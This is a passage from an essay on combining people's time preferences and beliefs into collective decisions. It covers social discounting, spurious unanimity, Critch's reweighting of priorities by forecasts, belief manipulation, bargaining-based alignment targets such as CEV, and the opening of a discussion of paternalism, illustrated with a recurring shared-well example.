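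Other economists, including Otto Eckstein, Joe Bain and Stephen Marglin, thought that public decisions should reflect only the preferences of people now alive (Feng and Ke 2018, *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*). Living citizens pay for public projects and elect the governments that choose them. Axtell and McRae (2006), in *Changing How We Discount to Make Public Policy More Responsive*, also want policy to follow citizens' time preferences. They object that the usual constant discount rate treats costs and benefits like financial assets, which is not how people discount. But a policy that followed people's actual discounting would also reflect the impatience they regret.

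Climate change made the dispute prominent. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government used a rate of pure time preference close to zero and called for strong, immediate action. William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion fails if one uses a market interest rate. He also thought Stern's approach was paternalistic. Millner, in *Non-Paternalistic Social Discounting*, quotes Nordhaus's remark that Stern was perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire."

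The charge of paternalism has some force when a policy overrides people's choices about their own later years, but much less when the harm falls on others, as most of the harm from climate change will. A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University notes that people's wish to consume sooner does little to justify discounting benefits to those not yet born. Market rates also cannot reflect what future people want, because they take no part in today's markets. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) review the market-based and ethical approaches to setting discount rates. They conclude that neither is immune to criticism, and that the case for market rates would not be entirely persuasive even if markets were perfect.

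Millner's own solution is for policymakers to respect the different ethical views people may hold in the future. He shows that policymakers who do this must agree about pure time preference in the long run, however much they disagree at the start. But to reach this agreement, each must give some weight to views they think are wrong.

### Why a planner might be more patient than the people it serves

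Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, give a reason for patience that does not depend on future generations. Economists often use market rates because these seem to respect private preferences, but Caplin and Leahy say that this practice "rests on faith, not on logic." Market rates reflect how people weigh the present against the future, but not how the same people will later weigh what is then the present against the past.

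A woman of 30 who discounts the future at 5% a year gives an enjoyment at 60 23% of the weight she gives the same enjoyment now. Her choice at 30 represents her preferences at every age only if she agrees at 60 that the enjoyment at 30 mattered more than four times as much. If she instead cares equally about both when she is 60, she will regret having spent so much. A planner (an imagined official who decides for everyone) might give equal weight to her views at both ages. The planner would then count the later enjoyment as 62% of the earlier one, which is a discount rate of about 1.6% a year.

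In this example, following her choices at 30 gives no weight to what she will prefer when she is older, which is why Caplin and Leahy regard private choices as the most short-sighted of the efficient outcomes. Their argument applies only to people whose view of the past changes, so it gives a planner no reason to overrule the contented neighbour. It also does not settle how far to trust the older woman, who can now wish she had saved more without having to give anything up.

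### Two groups and a hundred years

A planner also has to deal with people whose discount rates differ. Suppose half the population has a pure time preference of 1% a year and the other half has one of 5%. A project will produce 1,000,000 units of wellbeing at some future date. The planner works out what that is worth to each group today and averages the results.

| Delay | Value to the 1% group | Value to the 5% group | Average | Effective yearly rate |
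|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 990,000 | 952,000 | 971,000 | 3.0% |
| 50 years | 608,000 | 87,000 | 348,000 | 2.1% |
| 100 years | 370,000 | 7,600 | 189,000 | 1.7% |

The effective rate falls because the 5% group gives almost no weight to the distant future. By year 100, the patient group accounts for 98% of the total value. Applying a middle rate of 3% to everyone would give about 52,000, a very different answer. Long, Zerbe and Davis, in *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals’ Time Preferences*, similarly find that discounting each citizen's benefits at that citizen's own rate gives substantially different results from using one social rate.

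A falling rate makes the group change its plans. Suppose it owns a wood that it can fell in year 50 for a benefit of 100, or in year 51 for a benefit of 102. Today's average values are 34.8 for felling in year 50 and 34.9 for felling in year 51, so the group plans to wait. When year 50 arrives, a population with the same mix of rates compares 100 now with 102 × 0.971, or about 99, and fells the wood. No individual has been inconsistent, because anyone with a 1% rate would choose to wait on both occasions and anyone with a 5% rate would choose year 50 on both.

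### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that other ways of combining people's preferences have the same trouble as averaging. They consider groups whose members each have a constant discount rate, but not all the same one. They require a rule to score every possible stream of benefits, follow the group whenever it is unanimous, and rank streams the same way whatever the date. The only rules that meet these requirements follow the preferences of one person, or of several people with identical preferences.

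The natural compromise, a discount rate somewhere in the middle, fails because it can overrule everyone. In this example, adapted from theirs, Ann cares only about the first year, Ben counts each year half as much as the year before, and Cath counts all years equally.

| Plan | Wellbeing in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Value to Cath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
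| Late | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose first that the group contains only Ann and Cath, who both prefer Late to Level. A planner who averages their discount factors will reason as Ben does and choose Level instead.

Voting does not help either. When all three vote, Ann and Cath choose Late over Level, Ann and Ben choose Early over Late, and Ben and Cath choose Level over Early. Each plan loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting always produces such cycles if no majority shares a discount rate and the range of possible plans is wide enough.

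The theorem needs at least three periods, since with only two an average discount rate would work. It also does not apply when everyone discounts at the same rate, even if their tastes differ.

The result also matters for deciding what counts as a mistake. When discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding up people's discounted values gives a benefit in *t* years a weight of 1/(1 + *t*). Economists often use this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, to describe people with poor self-control. Someone who looked only at totals for the whole population might therefore wrongly conclude that individuals have poor self-control.

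Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose for others. Sixty participants made a series of choices for groups of three. The researchers gave group members different discount factors and worked out what each option was worth to them. In one choice, the earlier option paid the three members 105, 105 and 80 (290 in total), while the later one paid 32, 144 and 80 (256). When the researchers delayed both options by one period, the earlier option paid 21, 95 and 80 (196) and the later one paid 6, 130 and 80 (216), so the later option now had the larger total.

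More than a third of the participants switched in exactly this way. Across all such pairs of choices, 75% of participants leaned towards the present, and only one person was consistent throughout. About a third chose as though they cared only about the total, and the others also cared to some extent about inequality. No real time passed between the options, so the participants' own impatience can't explain the switches, but the experiment also provides little evidence about how officials behave when the delays are real.

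### Keeping to a plan

*Collective intertemporal choice* separates *time consistency*, which requires the best plan at one date to remain the best later, from *time invariance*, which requires preferences to look the same from every date. A person with a constant discount rate meets both demands. A mixed group can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance, tying its discount rates to calendar dates instead of restarting them each year.

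*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reaches a similar result by letting people's weights change over time. In the example of the wood, keeping to the original plan gives the patient group 87% of the weight in year 50. Impatient people alive today may accept this because they care so little about year 50. But the impatient people alive in year 50 may never have agreed to it, and they will be outweighed in the decision about the wood because of a bargain their grandparents made.

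Other work relaxes different assumptions. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) finds the same conflict in choices between rewards with uncertain arrival dates, and avoids it by allowing the group a wider class of preferences than economists usually do. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) proposes a rule that accepts inconsistency, and notes that governments are inconsistent for other reasons too, such as elections that replace one party with another.

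### Counting people not yet born

So far the planner has counted only one generation. In *Inequality and Social Discounting*, Farhi and Werning (2007) model parents who care about their children. Even so, the efficient plan for the first generation makes inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption shrinks towards zero. The paper then considers plans that value later generations directly, which makes the planner more patient than private individuals.

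Feng and Ke do the same for a population with many different discount rates. They change the Pareto principle so that the planner must follow a unanimous preference only when everyone in the present and all future generations shares it. In Jackson and Yariv's version, the planner must follow the present generation whenever it is unanimous, even if everyone now alive wants to wreck the environment for their own benefit. Under Feng and Ke's version, the planner can use one constant discount rate without ignoring anybody.

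Adding up only the present generation's preferences gives a discount rate that starts high and falls. The planner can also count the preferences of future people, who care fully about benefits in their own time. By giving suitable weights to the people of each later year, the planner can add enough value to the near future to keep the rate constant.

How low the planner's discount rate must be depends on whether people want the same things. If they do, it only has to be below the rate of the most impatient group, which is 5% in the example. If their tastes differ, it generally has to be below the rate of the most patient group, which is 1%. Suppose the 1% group cares only about parks, the 5% group cares only about roads, and the planner values parks and roads equally in every year. People in the 1% group today value a park next year at 0.99 of a park now. The planner also gives some weight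 to next year's members of that group, who will value that park as a full park. Its discount factor for parks must therefore be above 0.99, which means a rate below 1%. Since the planner uses one rate for everything, its rate for roads must also be below 1%.

Feng and Ke think this result might justify Stern's near-zero rate. But they also point out that a very small difference in tastes can move the limit from the least patient group's rate to the most patient group's, so their result is a poor guide to the exact rate. The result also assumes, without supporting the claim, that the planner ought to count future generations, and Marglin would not accept that premise.

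### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts about the discount rate governments should use for long-term projects. The recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. A benefit worth £1,000,000 in 100 years is worth the full million today at 0%, about £138,000 at 2%, and about £73 at 10%.

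Despite this range, more than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2% acceptable. But most of them did not follow the simple Ramsey Rule, so they may have accepted the same number for different reasons. Their agreement also doesn't show that they would discount future people's welfare, because expected growth could account for the whole 2%. Where the rate does rest on an ethical judgement, economists have no special authority to make it for everyone else.

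### Outvoting the impatient

Suppose the town taxes its residents to remove chemicals that will harm only people born more than a century from now. Residents who object must pay, but the town is acting for the people who will drink the water, so the tax is not paternalistic. It would be dishonest to tell the objectors that they would want the tax if they understood their own interests.

Even if the tax isn't paternalistic, it could still wrong people, so it needs a justification. Justifying it is fairly easy when the present generation would otherwise poison its successors. It is harder when the town wants residents to save more for descendants who will probably be richer than they are anyway.

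The town also has to decide how much it can demand of people today. With no pure time preference, a gain of 1 unit a year for 10,000 years would justify a loss of almost 10,000 units now. At a rate of 1%, the same gain would justify a loss of only about 100. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) that treating all generations alike is reasonable in itself, but can require more saving than anyone may fairly ask of one generation. On his view, people may give some priority to themselves. A project can then give future people's welfare full weight and still limit what it takes from people today.

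Future people can't have any decision weight, so somebody living has to speak for them. This is open to abuse, because people who don't yet exist can't contradict anyone who claims their support. A project is better justified when it relies on needs that almost any future population will have, such as clean water, than when it relies on guesses about their tastes, such as whether they will care that a woodland was preserved.

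## Combining the preferences of people who hold different beliefs

A group whose members discount the future at different rates has trouble forming one consistent preference even when everyone agrees about the facts. The hundred residents who share the well, by contrast, want the same things, but sixty of them put the chance of poison at 5% and forty put it at 90%. In larger populations people usually differ in both their beliefs and their wants, and a project that acts for all of them needs a way to combine these into one decision.

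### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual starting point is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups whose members agree on probabilities. He assumed that each person ranks risky options by *expected utility*, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He also assumed that the group ranks options in this way and obeys the Pareto principle, so that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

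group utility = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

To see why it has to be a sum, suppose two people can either have 5 units each or toss a fair coin for 10 units, with nothing for the loser. Each expects 5 units either way, so both are indifferent, and the group must be indifferent too. The group must therefore value "5 each" at the average of its values for "10 and 0" and "0 and 10". A sum does this, but a rule that gave extra credit for equality would favour "5 each" even though both people are indifferent.

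The theorem does not settle the weights. Utilitarians make them equal, which requires a common scale for measuring different people's wellbeing.

### The duel

Harsanyi's result depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to show what happens when they don't. In a version with larger numbers than the paper's, each man values winning at 10 units, losing at −50 and calling off the fight at 0. Each is 90% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4 units and wants to fight. By the Pareto principle, the group should prefer the duel too. But one man must win and the other must lose, so the true total is 10 − 50 = −40 units.

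Fighting is worthwhile for either man only if his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. They can't both have such a chance, so at least one of them is wrong. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win and about which result would be better.

People who want opposite things can agree on an option because they expect different results from it. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He imagines a small, poor country that an international organisation could give a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want their traditional way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and businesses to end it. The rest love the old ways and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives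 the organisation no reason to pay for it. In his view, a preference counts in favour of an option only because of the reasons behind it, and here the reasons conflict. He doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea, because conflicting reasons don't settle the matter either way.

These examples don't require anyone to be foolish, and Mongin assumes that everyone reasons perfectly well from their own beliefs. He also distinguishes the Pareto principle from the principle that people should govern themselves. Two adults may have a right to fight, and a country may have a right to its bridge, whether or not the result will be good for them. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler likewise claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that anyone should stop it.

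Spurious unanimity would also be easy to produce. Mongin shows that if two people assign different probabilities to some event, and disagree about which of two outcomes is better, there are infinitely many gambles that both will accept for opposite reasons. (The proof assumes that any event can be split into smaller and smaller possibilities.) A machine searching for plans that everyone would approve could therefore find any number of these gambles.

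### Why one rule can't do everything

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) considered a natural way for a group to make decisions. The group combines its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities, separately combines their values into one utility function, and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. They found that no such rule can follow every unanimous preference without making one member a dictator.

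Suppose, for example, that the duellists' planner accepts the first man's belief that he has a 90% chance of winning, and gives the second man one-twentieth of the first man's weight. If that belief is right, the second man's expected payoff is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44 units. The planner scores the duel at 4 − 44/20 = +1.8 and allows it, as both men wish.

Now suppose the men propose a different contest in which the first man's stakes are a tenth as large, so he would gain 1 unit or lose 5. The second man's stakes and both men's confidence stay the same. Both men still want to compete, but the planner scores this contest at 0.4 − 2.2 = −1.8 and refuses. If the planner reduced the second man's weight again, the two men would still agree on some contests that the planner would refuse, ones in which the first man has even less at stake. To agree with both men every time, the planner has to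 give the second man no weight.

Mongin describes a later version of the theorem, which he proved in 1995. If the group must follow its members whenever they all strictly prefer one option, either its probabilities or its utilities will be those of one member. If it must also follow those who have a preference whenever the others are indifferent, no rule can meet both requirements.

According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping the requirement that the group be consistent and giving up the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler worried that if nobody can combine everyone's preferences, a ruling party might feel free to ignore the people who voted against it.

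### Which unanimous preferences to respect

They apply the Pareto principle only to options whose risks everyone assesses in the same way. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. This excludes the duel, since the men disagree about the odds. The restricted principle is still enough to prove that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and that its belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs, with weights that add up to one. The second result is surprising because the principle now covers only cases in which people's beliefs agree. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

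But people can agree about a probability for bad reasons. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains mostly black balls and, say, 10% white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew white too. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, their average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

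If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that the restricted Pareto principle goes wrong in such cases, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call "complementary ignorance". The principle requires the group to follow an agreement that exists only because each member has a different piece of the evidence. Pooling people's evidence is therefore better than averaging their conclusions, at least when they can explain what they know.

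Two other proposals test a unanimous preference by what people would want if their beliefs were different. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, assume that people's beliefs can be wrong but their tastes can't. If I swap my apple for your pear because we like different fruit, we both gain, but if we trade because we expect different things to happen, one of us may be mistaken. They would respect a unanimous preference only if some single belief, if everyone held it, would give each person a reason for that preference. The duel fails this *no-betting* test because no probability gives both men a better than five-in-six chance. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the option under their own belief and under every other person's.

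The two tests can give different answers about the well. Suppose the forty residents who fear the water have bought filters, so that each would lose only 1 unit instead of 10 if the water were poisoned. They expect to lose 0.9 units if the well stays open and 1 if it closes. The sixty, who have no filters, expect to lose 0.5 units if it stays open and 1 if it closes. All hundred therefore want it open, the sixty because they trust the water and the forty because they have filters. But the best evidence still puts the chance of poison at 80%, so the town should expect to lose 60 × 8 + 40 × 0.8 = 512 units if the well stays open and 100 if it closes.

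This agreement passes the no-betting test, since all hundred would want the well open if they all put the chance of poison at 5%. It fails the stricter test because, given what the forty believe, each of the sixty would lose 9 units. The stricter test does better here, but it often leaves a group with no unanimous preference to follow. Neither test compares people's beliefs with the evidence, so leaving the well open would pass both if all hundred residents believed the chance was 5%.

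Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, suggest that the no-betting test may be too narrow in another way, because it suits people who can put an exact probability on everything, which many people can't do.

### People who reserve judgement

A resident who thinks the chance of poison is between 5% and 50% can't say whether the well should close, because closing it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) studied how a group should treat people like her. They argue that her silence shows she has some reason to doubt each option.

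They first tried a mirror image of the Pareto principle, under which the group should not say that option X is at least as good as option Y if no member is willing to say so. This leads to a more severe impossibility than the earlier ones. If people's tastes are varied enough, the group can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people all share one exact probability. Otherwise it has to follow a single person's tastes, even if everybody has the same range of beliefs.

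The cause is spurious unanimity again. Suppose two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. Events abroad will decide which of them gains 30 units from the reform and which loses 70, and both think that each has between a 20% and an 80% chance of being the winner. At an 80% chance, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = +10 to a politician. So neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and the group must not say so either. But the reform will produce a total of 30 − 70 = −40 whatever happens, so a planner who counts the politicians equally should prefer the status quo. The politicians agree only because each uses a different part of the same range to justify his doubts.

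Kurata and Nakamura's remedy is to apply the principle only where people agree about which outcomes are better. They show that the group must then take a range of beliefs seriously too. However we choose one plausible belief from each member, the group's range must include some weighted average of those beliefs. Suppose the two politicians would now gain and lose together, and the reform is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 70%. One puts that chance at 60% to 80% and the other at 20% to 30%, so neither will endorse the reform. A group that adopted 80% as its only estimate would endorse it. The principle forbids this, so a town council, for example, could not keep only the estimates that suited its plans.

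### Four ways to decide about the well

Without the filters, each of the hundred residents loses 10 units if the water is poisoned and 1 unit if the well closes. The town could combine their views in at least four ways.

| Method | Keep the well open | Close the well | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 votes | 40 votes | Open |
| Add up what each person expects to lose on their own belief | 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 9 = 390 | 100 | Close |
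| Average the beliefs (39%) | 100 × 3.9 = 390 | 100 | Close |
| Use the best evidence (80%) | 100 × 8 = 800 | 100 | Close |

Only the vote keeps the well open, because it doesn't measure how much each person expects to gain or lose. Each of the sixty expects to be half a unit better off with the well open, while each of the forty expects to be 8 units worse off.

Adding up people's own expectations corrects this, but the more a person underestimates a danger, the less the method protects them from it. It seems the most respectful method at first because it takes everyone at their word, but that means using the sixty's own 5% estimate of their risk of illness. In the example with filters, the expected losses add up to 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.9 = 66 units, so the well stays open and the sixty will probably be poisoned.

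Averaging people's beliefs gives the same total as adding up their expectations only when everyone has the same stakes. With the filters, an average belief of 39% gives an expected loss of about 250 units, and the well closes. Averaging is a reasonable hedge for a town that can't tell who is right, but it gives people with extreme views a lot of influence. If 94 residents put the chance of poison at 5% and six put it at 90%, the average is just over 10%, and the well closes. If the true chance were 2%, those six would have made the town give up 100 units to avoid an expected loss of 20.

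The fourth method corrects people's beliefs but keeps their tastes. Suppose one resident would lose 9 units instead of 1 by giving up her family's well. The town would count the 9 in full, even if others found her attachment silly, but it would not count her confidence that the water is safe. This makes the method the best of the four when the evidence is good, and the closest to acting on informed preferences. It also avoids most spurious unanimity, because the town calculates everyone's gains and losses from the same probability. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what the evidence shows.

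### Priorities that follow the forecasts

These methods all apply to a single decision. A machine that acted for the town over many years would learn whose predictions came true and could take this into account.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how a machine should serve two parties with different aims and different beliefs, such as two countries or a couple who own a household robot. He assumed the parties would want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by its own beliefs. He found that giving each party's preferences a fixed weight, as in Harsanyi's theorem, won't generally produce such a policy.

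*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a cake to show why giving people's preferences fixed weights can fail when their beliefs differ. Alice and Bob have a robot that will give one of them the whole cake or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy. A robot with fixed weights could not follow that policy, because any weights that led it to give Alice the whole red cake would also lead it to give her the whole green one.

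The theorem describes how the weights have to change. After each observation, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to that observation:

new weight = old weight × probability the party gave to what happened

Before it observes anything, a Pareto-optimal machine maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Each expected utility has one term for a red cake and one for a green cake, each multiplied by that person's own probability for that colour. When the cake turns out to be red, only the red terms matter. In those terms, Alice's utility carries her starting weight times 90%, and Bob's carries his starting weight times 10%. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor and their ratio would stay fixed, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case of the theorem.

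Suppose the town had let such a machine make its decisions and had given every resident the same starting weight. Two tests of the water then indicate poison. The sixty had given each of these results a 20% chance and the forty a 90% chance, whatever the other test showed.

| | Weight of the sixty | Weight of the forty | The sixty's share of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 60 | 40 | 60% |
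| After one result | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 25% |
| After two results | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 36 × 0.9 = 32.4 | about 7% |

In Critch's theorem, the sixty's *interests* lose weight along with their forecasts when the tests go against them. Ordinary learning uses the same arithmetic, but it would only lead a sensible council to trust their forecasts less. After the second test, each of the sixty counts about one-twentieth as much as each of the forty. If the machine had one dose of medicine, it would use it to spare one of the forty a loss of 1 unit rather than one of the sixty a loss of 10. The lower weight would also apply to schools, roads and everything else the machine decided, unless later observations favoured the sixty's predictions.

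### Whether the sixty agreed to this

The defence of this arrangement is that the sixty accepted it as a bet. Before the tests, they thought each one had an 80% chance of finding the water clean. If the forty gave a clean result only a 10% chance, one such result would have raised the sixty's share of the priority from 60% to 92%. Each group, by its own beliefs, could expect to gain from the first test, with the sixty expecting to have about 79% of the priority afterwards and the forty about 68%. Both groups would therefore have preferred this arrangement to a machine that kept everyone's weight fixed. The sixty would have accepted a larger share if the tests had favoured them, so they can hardly complain about getting a smaller one.

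The groups' expectations of 79% and 68% add up to 147%, so they can't both be right. Each group accepted the bet because it overestimated what it would get or thought the other group had overestimated. This is spurious unanimity in a new setting. The cake example shows it more clearly. The bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 units, while cutting the cake in half gives them 40. Alice gains from the bet only if the chance of a red cake is above two-thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one-third. No shared belief could make the bet worthwhile for both, so it fails the no-betting test. Anyone who doubts the Pareto principle in the case of the duel has the same reason to doubt it here.

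The forty also gain at the expense of the people who most needed protection from their own mistake. Luck egalitarians might hold the sixty responsible for a gamble they understood, but they would not usually let someone lose most of their claim to medical care because of one bad forecast. If the machine treated each household as a party, children would lose priority because of what their parents had believed.

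Critch's theorem applies only under the strong assumption that the parties have *common knowledge* of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows what the other believes, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. They must also have finished learning from their disagreement, so that neither wants to change their mind any further. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who begin with the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now disagree. So for the theorem to apply, the sixty and the forty must have started with different probabilities, not just seen different evidence. In a real town, many of the sixty would probably never have heard the forty's reasons. Critch and Russell suggest that future work should help the parties share information first, perhaps by offering them more weight in return.

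Critch and Russell present the theorem as a response to a safety problem, not as an account of fairness. They worry that two rival countries that can't agree on how to share a powerful AI may race to build separate ones, with less time to make either safe. A contract that each side expects to profit from might persuade them to share. But as Critch and Russell acknowledge, this only works if both sides still honour the contract after the bets have been settled, and a country that had lost most of its share would have a strong reason to break it.

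### Exaggerated beliefs

A project that averages people's beliefs also has to find out what those beliefs are, and people may not report them honestly. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) shows how extensive dishonest reporting can be even when everyone wants the same thing.

In their example, two people are investing a shared fund. One investment pays off if a certain event happens and the other pays off if it doesn't. The share of the fund that goes into the first investment equals the average of the probabilities the two people report for the event. Both want the fund to grow and have the same attitude to risk, but one believes the event has a 30% chance and the other believes it has a 60% chance. Honest reports would average 45%, which the second person thinks is too low, so she reports 90% to raise the average to 60%. The first person then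 reports 0% to bring it down, and she answers with 100%. Neither can go further, so the group settles on 50%, and someone who saw only the reports would think one person was certain the event wouldn't happen and the other was certain it would.

This happens whenever one person's belief is below 50% and the other's is above it. With more people, the reports become something like votes. If the town used this method to split a fund between bottled water and repairs to the well, the sixty would report 0% and the forty would report 100%, for an average of 40%. That is close to the honest average of 39% only by luck. If the forty really believed the chance was 45%, the honest average would be 21%, but they would still report 100%. The example assumes that everyone knows what the others believe, which is more realistic for two business partners than for a town.

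The decision about the well is even easier to manipulate, because the town closes the well whenever the average is above 10%. Any eleven residents could close it by reporting 100%, whatever the other 89 reported. They might do this because they sincerely fear the water or because they sell bottled water.

People can also lie about their tastes. Chambers and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont about rules that follow unanimous preferences and never reward lying about beliefs or tastes. In the setting they studied, every such rule assigns each possible state of the world to one person, who decides what happens in that state. One resident might decide what the town does if the water is poisoned, and another what it does if the water is safe.

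### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

A project could let people's representatives bargain instead of using a formula. Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he designed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, lets each delegate use its influence on the issues it cares about most. Yudkowsky liked this feature for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If a few people cared strongly about protecting animals and hardly anyone else had much to gain from hurting animals, that minority could get its way without taking control of the AI.

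Thomas Cederborg pointed out that the model's weakness is the random dictator who takes over if the talks fail. The more harm a group would do as dictator, the more it can demand from everyone else.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, and a good future is worth 1 unit to everyone else. If the group would do harm worth −*h* units to the others, the others can expect 0.99 − 0.01*h* units if talks fail. They should be willing to give up the rest of the future to prevent the talks from failing.

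| What the 1% would do to the others if it won | What the others can expect if talks fail | Most of the future they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them with nothing (*h* = 0) | 0.99 | 1% |
| Mild harm (*h* = 10) | 0.89 | 11% |
| Serious harm (*h* = 50) | 0.49 | 51% |
| Extreme harm (*h* = 99) | 0 | 100% |

Bluffing would not work if the machine could read people's real wishes. The danger comes from people who sincerely want others to suffer.

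*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post that develops this objection, considers several ways to fix the problem. Limiting the delegates to plans that leave nobody worse off would give them no plans to choose from, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make someone worse off. Replacing the random draw with majority rule would mean that a united 51% could torment the other 49% even if it cared only slightly about doing so, because a powerful AI would remove the risk of revolt that restrains majorities in ordinary politics.

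A third option is to add up utilities again, after rescaling them so that everyone's vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. This would settle the weights that Harsanyi left open, but it gives fanatics too much influence. Suppose Bob values exactly one outcome and finds all the others equally worthless. His utilities hardly vary, so the rescaling stretches them. With *N* possible outcomes, the gap between his best outcome and the rest becomes about √*N* units, while someone whose utilities are spread evenly has a gap of only about 3.5 units between best and worst. With a million outcomes, Bob could outvote nearly 300 such people. With 10²¹ outcomes, he could outvote everyone alive, and a powerful AI would have far more outcomes than that to choose from.

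The post concludes that the fault is in the idea of an AI that does what a group wants, because such an AI gives no individual any real influence over what it comes to want *for her*. That may be too sweeping. Robert Goodin's filters, which exclude malice from a decision or forbid certain results whatever the majority wants, would remove the hostile group's advantage. A project could also choose a safer fallback for failed talks, in which nobody gets to harm anyone. Either step requires a moral judgement before the bargaining starts, which the parliament was partly meant to avoid. Giving each person control over how the AI treats her would protect her from torturers, but it would not help the town with its well, which can't be closed for the forty and left open for the sixty.

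## The paternalism objection

Going by the best evidence protects the town's residents better than a vote does, but it overrules sixty adults about their own drinking water. The sixty could complain that they know their own lives better than the council does, or that the choice was theirs to make even if they made it badly. They could also say that the council has insulted them or treated them as less than equal citizens.

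The shared well makes these complaints hard to judge, because others besides the sixty also drink from it. Suppose instead that Martin lives alone outside the town and has a well that nobody else uses. Closing it would make him 1 unit worse off, and drinking poisoned water would make him 10 units worse off. Based on the evidence, the chance that the water is poisoned is 80%, but Martin thinks it is 5%. If the council seals his well for his own sake over his objection, it is clearly acting paternalistically.

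### Who knows Martin's good best

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave the best-known argument for leaving Martin alone. Hardly anyone cares about a person's welfare as much as he does, and nobody else knows his feelings and circumstances so well. Officials have to rely on general rules, which may be wrong or may be applied to the wrong people. Others may advise Martin, and even press their advice on him, but "he himself is the final judge."

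Mill thought the strongest argument against interference was that the public usually interferes in the wrong place. A majority deciding how people should treat one another has to consider how the rule would affect its own members, but when it decides how other people should run their private lives, it mostly enforces its own tastes. One of his examples is the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power. They were sure they were right, as people who make such laws generally are, so anyone who accepts that a majority may make such laws has to accept it even when they think the majority is wrong.

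Mill's argument is only as strong as the person's advantage in knowledge. Martin knows how much he would mind being ill and how much trouble it would be to fetch water elsewhere, but laboratory staff know more about what is in the well. The argument therefore gives us much more reason to defer to his judgement of what the risk would mean to him than to his figure of 5%.

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) finds two arguments in Mill, one about consequences and one about the absolute value of free choice. He thinks the first can establish only a presumption against interference, because interfering will sometimes do more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a complete ban on interference may still be the best rule if officials can't tell when interfering would do more good than harm. Sealing a well as dangerous as Martin's saves its owner 7 units on average. But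 if officials can't distinguish it from nine safe wells and seal all ten, the other nine owners lose 1 unit each, so the policy does more harm than good.

### The value of choosing badly

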